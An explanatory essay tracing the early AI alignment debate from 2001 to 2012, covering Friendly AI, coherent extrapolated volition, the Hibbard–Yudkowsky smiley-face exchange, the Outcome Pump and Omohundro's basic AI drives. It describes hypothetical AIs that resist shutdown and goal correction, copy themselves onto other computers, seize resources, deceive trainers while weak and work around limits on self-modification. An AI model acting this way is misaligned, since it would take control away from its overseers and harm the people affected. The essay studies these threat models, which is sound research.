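# Would a Superintelligence Do What Its Makers Meant? The Early AI Alignment Debate and How Its Framing Changed

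## The question and the people who were asking it around 2011

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small circle of researchers, forum writers and donors worked on a version of this problem for machines that did not yet exist. They wrote about superintelligence, meaning a system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. They argued over whether such a system would understand what its creators wanted, and whether understanding would lead it to comply. Around 2011 most of them used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and the word "alignment" came later.

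Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm worked at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit at the centre of the debate, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In one example from *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they imagine a superintelligent machine programmed to maximise human pleasure. Its programmers have based their definition of pleasure on the neuroscience of the day, according to which certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. The machine could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to put the maximum gloss on everything people feel. Or it could restructure their brains so that the gloss attaches to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. Either way, the machine would maximise pleasure as its program defines it, but its makers would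 be appalled.

Three things could have gone wrong here. Perhaps the machine did not know what its makers meant by happiness. Such a machine might notice that contented people seldom complain, conclude that silent people are contented, and sedate a whole town. If asked beforehand how the townspeople would feel about the plan, it would wrongly predict gratitude. More evidence about people would correct this misunderstanding.

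Perhaps the makers could not say what they meant. The machine may then predict their horror perfectly and still rewire them, because the goal they wrote specifies neural activity but omits consent, variety and everything else they cared about. More evidence about people would not help, because the definition is at fault. A new definition may just introduce another fault. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would seem to do best by painlessly killing everyone.

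The makers might also state the right goal, and the machine might explain it back correctly but still do something else, because the way it was built gave it a different aim. This failure is the hardest to see from outside, since only the machine's behavior reveals it, and that may happen late.

Writers of the period did not always distinguish between knowing what people mean, specifying it and acting on it. Muehlhauser and Helm compare their machine to a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that gives people fifty years to hand it a consistent set of moral principles and then irreversibly enforces them throughout the universe. They define the genie partly by its literalness, saying that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". Much of the later quarrel was about sentences like this, which can be read in two ways. The genie might be unable to grasp what the speaker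 meant, or it might grasp it and have no reason to care. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, in which the machine is extremely good at achieving its goals in all sorts of environments, many of them presumably full of people whose meaning it would need to follow.

### The machine they had in mind

The case depends on a particular idea of how an advanced AI would work. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, programs whose only goal is to maximise an expected reward signal. They had in mind a future design with an explicit utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The machine compares its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected utility:

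EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, U(o) is the number the utility function gives that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose the goal is to satisfy human desires, scored from 0 to 100. With invented numbers, building a utopia might have a 60 per cent chance of scoring 90 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 50, for an expected score of 74. Rewiring everyone to desire only to lie on the ground might have a 99 per cent chance of scoring 100, for an expected score of at least 99. Muehlhauser and Helm think rewiring would score higher because a single person's preferences are often incoherent, so that no world could satisfy them all, and because different people's desires conflict.

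The formula also shows why knowledge alone didn't reassure them. Whatever the machine learns about people goes into P, while U stays as the programmers wrote it. If the machine learns that people would hate its plan, this affects the sum only to the extent that they would get in the way.

They expected such a machine to begin as a seed AI, a modest first program that can improve its own design. Each improvement would make it a better designer, so the next would come sooner or go further. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb to abilities far beyond the human range. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early planning document, includes a note added after the Institute was founded in July 2000. The note reduces the whole technological timetable to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. By 2011 the idea had become a research problem. When Karnofsky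 (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff, they said one of their main theoretical questions was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal.

If that problem has a solution, the makers get one chance to apply it. They can edit the machine's goal before the explosion, but afterwards it keeps that goal and they can no longer stop it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's donors, said in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a call and follow-up emails, that every form of very rapid takeoff is dangerous because nobody can correct or reverse it. The Institute's writers also did not expect a machine to correct a bad goal as it became more intelligent, a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed as the orthogonality thesis.

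In this picture, two of the three questions have nearly obvious answers. The machine's knowledge of people grows with its other abilities, and it acts on its utility function because it is designed to. Almost all the danger then lies in specifying that function, and the Institute's writers thought human values were far too complex to fit into a short definition. This conclusion depends on the assumed design. A language model of the 2020s learns a good deal about what people usually mean from a vast amount of human writing, and no programmer writes its values down as a utility function. Its developers shape its conduct through further training and can release a corrected version, so they can study by experiment whether it acts on what it knows.

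The worry was much older than the Institute. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. A review of old forecasts by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to make themselves smarter would find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closest to the later debate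 in a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote in a footnote. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may discover too late that it has misread their goals. He also warned that people deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it, when in fact "our goals themselves are ambiguous". Finally, he warned that the slightest careless design might lead programs that make themselves ever more powerful to put their own goals ahead of ours. These dangers of misreading, ambiguity and disobedience correspond closely to knowing, specifying and acting, and Minsky distinguished them more clearly than many later writers did.

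### The people and their standing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was still tiny in early 2011, when its staff gave Karnofsky the names of four full-time employees, with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and described a programme of visiting fellows who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Expenses were about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been somewhat higher, and $250,000 of it came from the investor Peter Thiel. An unaffiliated LessWrong member who had expected a broad base of small donors went through the Institute's tax filings in *SIAI* (2011) and found that Thiel and two others had given $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support. The donor base was widening, though. MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) reports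 that a fundraising drive that summer brought in $125,000, which larger backers matched.

The Singularity Institute's audience was far larger than its staff. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports about 1,000 attendees at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and more than 100,000 unique visitors a month to its online forum, LessWrong. It also calls the Institute the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. That description is generous to the Institute, since Tallinn knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted.

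LessWrong was a forum about how to reason well, and AI was one subject among several. *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports the members' survey of themselves, which 1,090 people answered. Their average age was 27, 89 per cent were men, and 43 of them worked in AI. Asked which catastrophe they feared most, 180 chose unfriendly AI and 194 chose an engineered pandemic. One member's further analysis showed that people with stronger ties to the forum were more likely to share the Institute's concern and choose AI.

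The academic side of the debate was based in Oxford, where Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with a small part of a donation from the technology author James Martin. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money was enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main focus by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew too large. An early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* circulated at a conference the institute held in January 2011, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind.

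Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled the audience at that conference, and the replies suggest that even there people did not all imagine the same kind of machine. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Of the 32 who said what the first such system would be like, only 12 expected a wholly artificial design of the sort Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about, while 12 expected something substantially inspired by the brain and 8 expected a close copy of the brain. Only 35 people replied, about two in five of those present, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a large grain of salt".

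A different group wanted to build general AI and was less concerned with its dangers. AGI-11, the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, met at Google's offices in Mountain View in August 2011. Its series was billed as the only major one devoted wholly to human-level AI and beyond. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks, 2011) collects the conference's 28 full papers and 26 short ones, chosen from 103 submissions. The two groups overlapped. Yudkowsky planned to attend, hoping to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team, and Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks of Google, one of the volume's editors, as telling AI developers that they ought to listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them.

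Most established AI researchers did not listen to these warnings. In 2008 the president of their main professional association convened a panel of leading figures on the field's long-term future. Its interim report is Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. Selman, its co-chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the members had found them too alarmist.

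Sociologists have since studied what this circle grew into. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and traces how it works through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper mostly covers the richer field of the 2020s, but some of these practices already existed in 2011. LessWrong was the forum, and the Oxford poll was a small forecasting exercise. The Institute's plan listed prizes among the things it would do if its yearly fundraising grew by half a million dollars.

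The first outside donors found it hard to judge a group whose subject had no recognised experts. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by Karnofsky, took the risks of AI seriously and regretted that many people laughed them off, but still advised against counting the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky explained that the arguments were interesting and had met few decisive rebuttals, but that this might be because the people best placed to answer were "more or less ignoring you". Karnofsky asked for patents, publications or commercial products as proof of ability. The staff agreed about publications but were warier of products, because general knowledge about building powerful AI might help someone else build an unfriendly one first.

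According to the Institute's staff, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and became a donor. On the call with Karnofsky in May, Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and objected to the comparison. Amodei thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. In Amodei's view, there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like the one they imagined, and trying to defuse it might set it off.

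## Wishes, smiling faces and the complexity of human values, 2001 to 2010

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written before the Singularity Institute was a year old, Yudkowsky (2001) explained at nearly book length what the designer of a benevolent machine would have to build. He argued that a Friendly AI would have to stay friendly however intelligent it became. Designers therefore could not rely on it being slow-witted or misinformed, since it would outgrow those limits as it improved, and to be cautious they should assume they could not restrain it by force.

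They also could not list the right action for every situation. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would not need a rule about sides, because it could start from the shared aim and find out for itself which side is safer.

Yudkowsky hoped a Friendly AI would help with moral questions as well as factual ones. A perfect one would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong. If a later researcher found a better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. Yudkowsky presented this as an ideal to picture before thinking about trade-offs, but he kept one part of it as a requirement for real systems, which was that they should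 be sensitive to what their programmers intended, including which intentions mattered most.

Sceptics already had a stock counterexample, in which an AI asked to solve a famous problem in mathematics turns the whole solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky thought such stories mostly came from imagining the machine as a person. Everyone who hears the story knows that the outcome is unfriendly because of complicated machinery in their own heads. If an AI could fully understand that machinery, Yudkowsky wrote, "there may be no need for design compromises". Such an AI would work out much of its goal for itself, as long as somebody had built it to act on what its makers intended.

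Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an early and persistent critic. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Institute ignored politics and would leave the public at the mercy of whichever companies and governments built the largest machines. He also complained that its guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and said that a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations it can perform. He worried more about mistaken builders than selfish ones. He argued that anyone who fought for control of the machine's values without understanding how to transfer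 them would destroy themselves, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said".

A year later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the account of what the machine should aim at. In its central example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and advises anyone who finds a genie to lock it away unless it attends to volition and not just decisions.

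The proposal extends this to all of humanity. The machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up together for longer. The third condition can overrule a person's firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The person he hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, so the machine should leave it out of Fred's volition.

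Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky suggested ways to measure how reliable they are. A prediction has "spread" if Fred's future wishes are hard to foresee, "muddle" if they contradict each other, and "distance" if today's Fred would struggle to understand them. He wanted the machine to act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a confused one of 60 per cent. If the predictions as a whole were too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

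Yudkowsky allows the machine a complete readout of Fred's brain, so its knowledge of people is hardly in doubt. The difficulty is in the procedure that turns the readout into a volition. Calling a procedure's output a volition does not make it one, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Yudkowsky thought choosing a goal was less difficult than giving a machine any lasting goal that would not wipe out humanity. One of his examples was an AI that learns to make humans smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard thought the new theory was an improvement. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he credited it with removing the undefined terms but complained that it still discounted politics.

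### The exchange with Hibbard

The smiley-face example was an objection to Hibbard's own proposal. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had suggested giving intelligent machines an emotion, "unconditional love for all humans", instead of laws that constrain them. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them.

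Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003, arguing that quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy the machine just as well as people. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace humans or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that this described a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that a baby begins with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich set of values about its mother as it learns. An intelligent machine would likewise come to connect human happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

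The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing. In one of them, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared the proposal to a well-known story about army tanks, which he told at greater length in *Magical Categories* (2008). In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend,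 as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote to the published chapter, but the kind of failure it describes is real.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that he had never proposed using the army's sort of network. He argued that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any person could, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. He had also changed the design in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it recognised would reinforce what it learned. A second process would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward.

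Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was imagining a machine that knows "that's not what we really mean". He argued that the mistake seems stupid only to someone who already has the programmers' goal in mind. No separate intelligence inspects the code and sends it back if it does the wrong thing, he wrote, because "The AI *is* the code". He also argued that training would not catch the error in time. A young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers have no chance to tell it that these don't count. Once it can make them, the reward from so many tiny faces far outweighs its trainers' frowns.

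In his second message, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to choose whether machines that learn from rewards had to fail at intelligence, or could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness. He argued that the network in the tank story was unintelligent, and that the smiley-face example combined a generally brilliant machine with an absurdly incompetent recogniser. He offered Yudkowsky a stronger design to attack, a superintelligence that would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so as people changed. It would have a detailed model of what gives each person lasting happiness, and would give more weight to misery than to joy. It would count every death as the worst possible unhappiness, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

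Yudkowsky chose the failure of friendliness and dismissed the stronger design as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He conceded that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. That is easy because the difference is in the data, but nothing in the pictures determines whether both belong in the class that earns a reward. If the training set contains human smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones, "human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit it perfectly, and more computing power does not help to decide between them.

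Hibbard accepted the distinction in his third message but not the conclusion. He argued that people know what others mean because they broadly agree on how to classify things. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them, and so could "know what we mean" in the same way. He thought a proof of permanent friendliness was impossible, and that a design more likely to be friendly was about the best anyone could achieve. His public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was harsher. It accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face.

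Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the 2001 design. Hibbard wanted to take a recogniser from simple machines and build it permanently into the values of cleverer ones, so nothing the superintelligence later learned about happiness would change what rewarded it. The objection is weaker against the 2004 design, in which the recogniser keeps learning, so what the machine learns can change its goal. Yudkowsky saw no important difference and merely replaced the smileys with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which a machine that had learned what people mean by agreement would not accept. But tying the machine's goal to people's reactions gives it a reason to change the people. Hibbard eventually reached this conclusion himself in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he admitted that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and declared the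 smiley-face argument moot.

These messages already contain nearly all the arguments in the later quarrel over "dumb superintelligence". Critics again said that a machine cannot be brilliant and also stupid about what people want, and the Institute's defenders again answered that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. Richard Loosemore, one of those critics, returned to the Hibbard exchange by name in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

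### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), took intelligence out of the example altogether. The story concerns an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and no mind. Its user describes an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. A user can also set different reset probabilities for different outcomes, which makes some of them likelier and others less likely. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome and r(o) is its chance of triggering a reset, the new probability is

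P′(o) = P(o) × (1 − r(o)) / Σ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. A fair coin with a 99 per cent reset chance on heads and 1 per cent on tails comes up tails 99 times in 100.

Now your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. The Pump does not understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. You show it her photograph and set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her broken body high into the air. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, which should protect you from bad outcomes. But as you reach for it, a burning beam crushes you, so the button goes unpressed, just as it would have after a good outcome.

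You might repair the wish by ruling out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, but your mother could then fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You might ask for her to be outside the building's boundaries, but the walls could crumble until there are no boundaries, or a rescue worker could carry out her corpse after the fire. Each repair rules out only an event you foresaw, when you wanted to prevent her death however it happened.

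So you might ask for her to live. But you would rather she came out unburned than burned, and being unhurt but terrified by a monster is worse than walking out beside a fireman. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island is better than death but worse than a life among her friends. You would let the family dog die to save her, though you would prefer not to. Would you accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue? Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

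Yudkowsky measures the size of a morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A line or two of code can print the digit 7 a million times. A million random coin tosses have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the list. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount. For a morality, the output is every judgement you would make about every possible outcome. Since your brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce these judgements, but Yudkowsky argues that it would be long and would not reduce to "maximise happiness" or "maximise reproductive success".

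The example makes a good case that a short description of a goal leaves out most of what its author cares about, and that adding exceptions one at a time will not fix this. The evidence that human values are very complex is the long series of questions about dogs, murderers and fugues, which shows that many considerations can matter but not how many of them are independent.

The disaster also depends on how strongly the device favours one outcome over another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firefighter had a one in ten chance of bringing your mother out, and the fatal explosion had a one in 100,000 chance of happening. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the device weights it more than 10,000 times as heavily as the rescue. With a milder wish, the firefighter would probably have rescued her.

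The story also doesn't address whether a superintelligence would understand people, since the Pump understands nothing. Yudkowsky made this point in a note he added to the top of the essay in 2024. A long description can also be easy to convey, because someone who already has a detailed model of your mind may need only a few more words to pick out what you want. Yudkowsky allows for this by describing a genie to which you could safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". That wish can be short because the hard work of making a genie that shares your standards of judgement has already been done.

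### Ghosts and magical categories

Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) tried to explain why a real AI would not necessarily be more like a person than like the Pump, and so might not see that nobody wanted an explosion. Some beginners in programming write English explanations into their code to tell the computer what they want. One student's program printed a total before calculating it, and the student felt that the computer ought to put the steps in the obvious order. According to Yudkowsky, people make the same mistake about AI when they picture a small ghost in the machine that reads the program and decides whether to obey, because there is only the program. IBM's Deep Blue played better chess than its makers, but every move still followed from the code they wrote.

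The essay argues that a machine's understanding of its makers' wishes affects its decisions only if its design connects the two. Yudkowsky aimed it both at people who expected an AI to throw off good values and at people who expected it to throw off bad ones, since a machine has no true self underneath that would want to do either. But the essay does not show that the connection is hard to build. One reader pointed out that the student's jumbled steps would have worked in a different sort of programming language, because a computer can sort out the order itself. Programmers can therefore build a machine that recovers some of what they obviously meant. Yudkowsky also wrote that "the ghost will not see" what seems obvious to the programmers unless they know how to make it see. That claim is about what the machine knows rather than what it acts on, and it made it easier for later critics to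 think that the Institute expected an ignorant machine.

In *Magical Categories*, published two months later, Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard and asked whether examples could specify a concept when definitions could not. The argument against relying on examples starts with the number of possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each image, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of those that remain, so after a million examples the number left is still 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). The examples alone cannot pick out one concept. The learner must favour some concepts before it sees any data, and these may not be the ones its teachers would favour.

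The counting argument alone proves too much, because it applies equally to tanks, chairs and every other concept that people and machines do learn. Yudkowsky argues that values are different because they involve what he calls unnatural categories, whose boundaries depend on what people care about. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whom doctors and machines kept alive while her family fought over whether to let her die. An AI that had studied only the living and the dead of ancient Greece could not work out whether disconnecting her was murder. The Greeks had no life support, so their judgements did not reflect the considerations her case raised. A superintelligence will create many more situations that its teachers never imagined.

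For this reason Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as a problem of "communication", of conveying the boundary of a word like "good" to the machine. The term blurs two of the three questions. It could mean that the machine fails to learn where people draw the line, or that it learns this but has a goal that draws the line elsewhere. Most of the essay concerns the second, the problem of specifying a goal by example. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be the wrong goal. The machine would behave well while it was weak, and later tear off people's faces, fix them in a grin and copy them. A reader pointed out that such a machine would have an even stronger reason to behave well at first. The few smiles it got from its programmers would matter very little compared with the number it could make once they trusted it, so its main motive would be to deceive them.

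Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, distinguished what a machine knows from how it acts more clearly than the essay had. He agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to capture its makers' intent. But he thought intelligence required the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it mistook them for happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Yudkowsky answered that more than one deep abstraction can fit the same examples. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an item of trade. He added that if the machine could tell faces from happiness, that counted against Hibbard, because a machine rewarded for faces would go on pursuing them.

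### How much a small error would cost

In January 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile as well as complex, so designers had little room for error. A machine with 95 per cent of human values could produce a future much less than 95 per cent as good. A mind that had almost everything people care about but lacked boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, would find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery and not care whether it had discovered anything. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) tentatively named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most damage, with the loss of any one enough to destroy most of what the future could be worth.

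Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile concerns how accurately human values must be specified. It requires the parts of value to combine more like factors in a product than like terms in a sum. If the worth of the future is sympathy × novelty × consciousness, setting any one of them to zero leaves nothing, whereas in a sum the other two would still count. Yudkowsky's examples suggest multiplication for a few central values but do not establish it for the rest. They also remove a value completely, so they are weak evidence about a machine that has every value but weighs some of them slightly wrong.

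Some readers objected that minds competing in a changing world would have to keep learning, so something like boredom would survive. Because Yudkowsky had in mind a single machine that had outgrown all its competitors, the objection applies mainly to futures without an intelligence explosion.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and regular contributor to LessWrong, accepted that human values are complex but questioned whether the outcome must be complex too. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) imagines an alien with every human value and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with pure pleasure. As long as it lacks the power to do so, it behaves much like a person. If it passed its values on to a superintelligence, the future would be very simple even though the values were not. Humans might be somewhat like the alien. A galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most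 of their desires, and only a few may keep growing with whatever is available. Programmers might be able to write those few values down by hand, and a superintelligence with only those values might deliver nearly everything people want. Dai notes that this works only if values are added together. If a small value multiplied a large one, programmers would have to include it too, and Dai was unsure whether human values add or multiply.

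In the discussion of Dai's post, the philosopher Toby Ord challenged the view, which many people on LessWrong held with near certainty, that no moral truths exist apart from what people happen to care about. He pointed to a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths do exist, while 27.7 per cent rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Another commenter replied that the figures were closer among specialists in the subject, at 42.5 and 38.2 per cent. The dispute mattered because a realist can more easily believe that morality is fundamentally simple, in which case a machine might discover it without an inventory of human desires. Yudkowsky thought moral claims could be true, but only as claims about fairness, freedom, happiness and the other things people mean by "morality". In his view, most possible minds would have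 no interest in these things, and might work out which actions are fair but still have no reason to choose them.

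## The argument that a superintelligence would pursue its goal and not our meaning, 2011 to 2012

Yudkowsky had made most of his case in essays and mailing-list replies. Between 2008 and 2012, conference papers and book chapters gave the argument a more academic form. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would behave alike in some dangerous ways. Bostrom argued that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, while Yudkowsky, and then Muehlhauser and Helm, argued that people would find it very hard to write a good goal down. Put together, their case has four premises:

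1. The machine is a powerful optimiser. In almost any environment, it finds the actions that best achieve its goal.
2. It protects that goal, because a machine with a different goal would do less to achieve this one. For similar reasons it protects itself and gathers resources.
3. Nothing about being intelligent pulls the goal towards what the makers meant.
4. The makers wrote the goal imperfectly, so a machine that fully achieves it will destroy things they care about.

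If all four are true, the machine pursues the goal as written and resists anyone who tries to correct it.

### The chess robot

The claim that the machine is an optimiser is partly a matter of definition. Muehlhauser and Helm used the term "machine superoptimizer" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as modesty and honesty. They meant only that the machine would be very capable of achieving its goals, whatever those were.

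Omohundro tried to show that real machines would come to fit this description whatever their original design. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation in Memphis in March 2008, summarises his argument. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A theorem from economics shows more generally that an agent is open to losing resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Evolution and market competition remove only the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite its own program could look for all its weaknesses in advance. Omohundro therefore expected such a machine to become increasingly like the rational agent of economic theory.

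Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits them, but it loses little if it never expects to meet one or refuses to bet, and tolerating some incoherence saves effort. The theorem therefore describes a pressure on machines to become consistent, and how far a particular machine does so depends on how much its inconsistencies harm it.

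Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that without very careful design, it would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, even if nobody programmed it to do so. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so given its goal, almost anything is better than being switched off. More hardware would let it play more chess, and its goal includes no concern for harm to the hardware's owners. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

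The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. A machine deciding whether to change its goal has to judge the results by the goal it has now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make a million of them if it kept that goal. If it switched its goal to making staples, it would make a thousand paperclips and a billion staples. The switch would be a great success by the new goal, but the machine would reject it because its current goal counts only paperclips. It would reject the goal its makers had intended for the same reason.

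Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent a machine from modifying itself. Designers might deny it access to its own code, or give it something like nausea at the thought of changing. But if changing would serve its goal, he argued, the machine would look for a way around either measure. It might build a second machine to run the altered program, or add a layer of software on top of its own and edit that.

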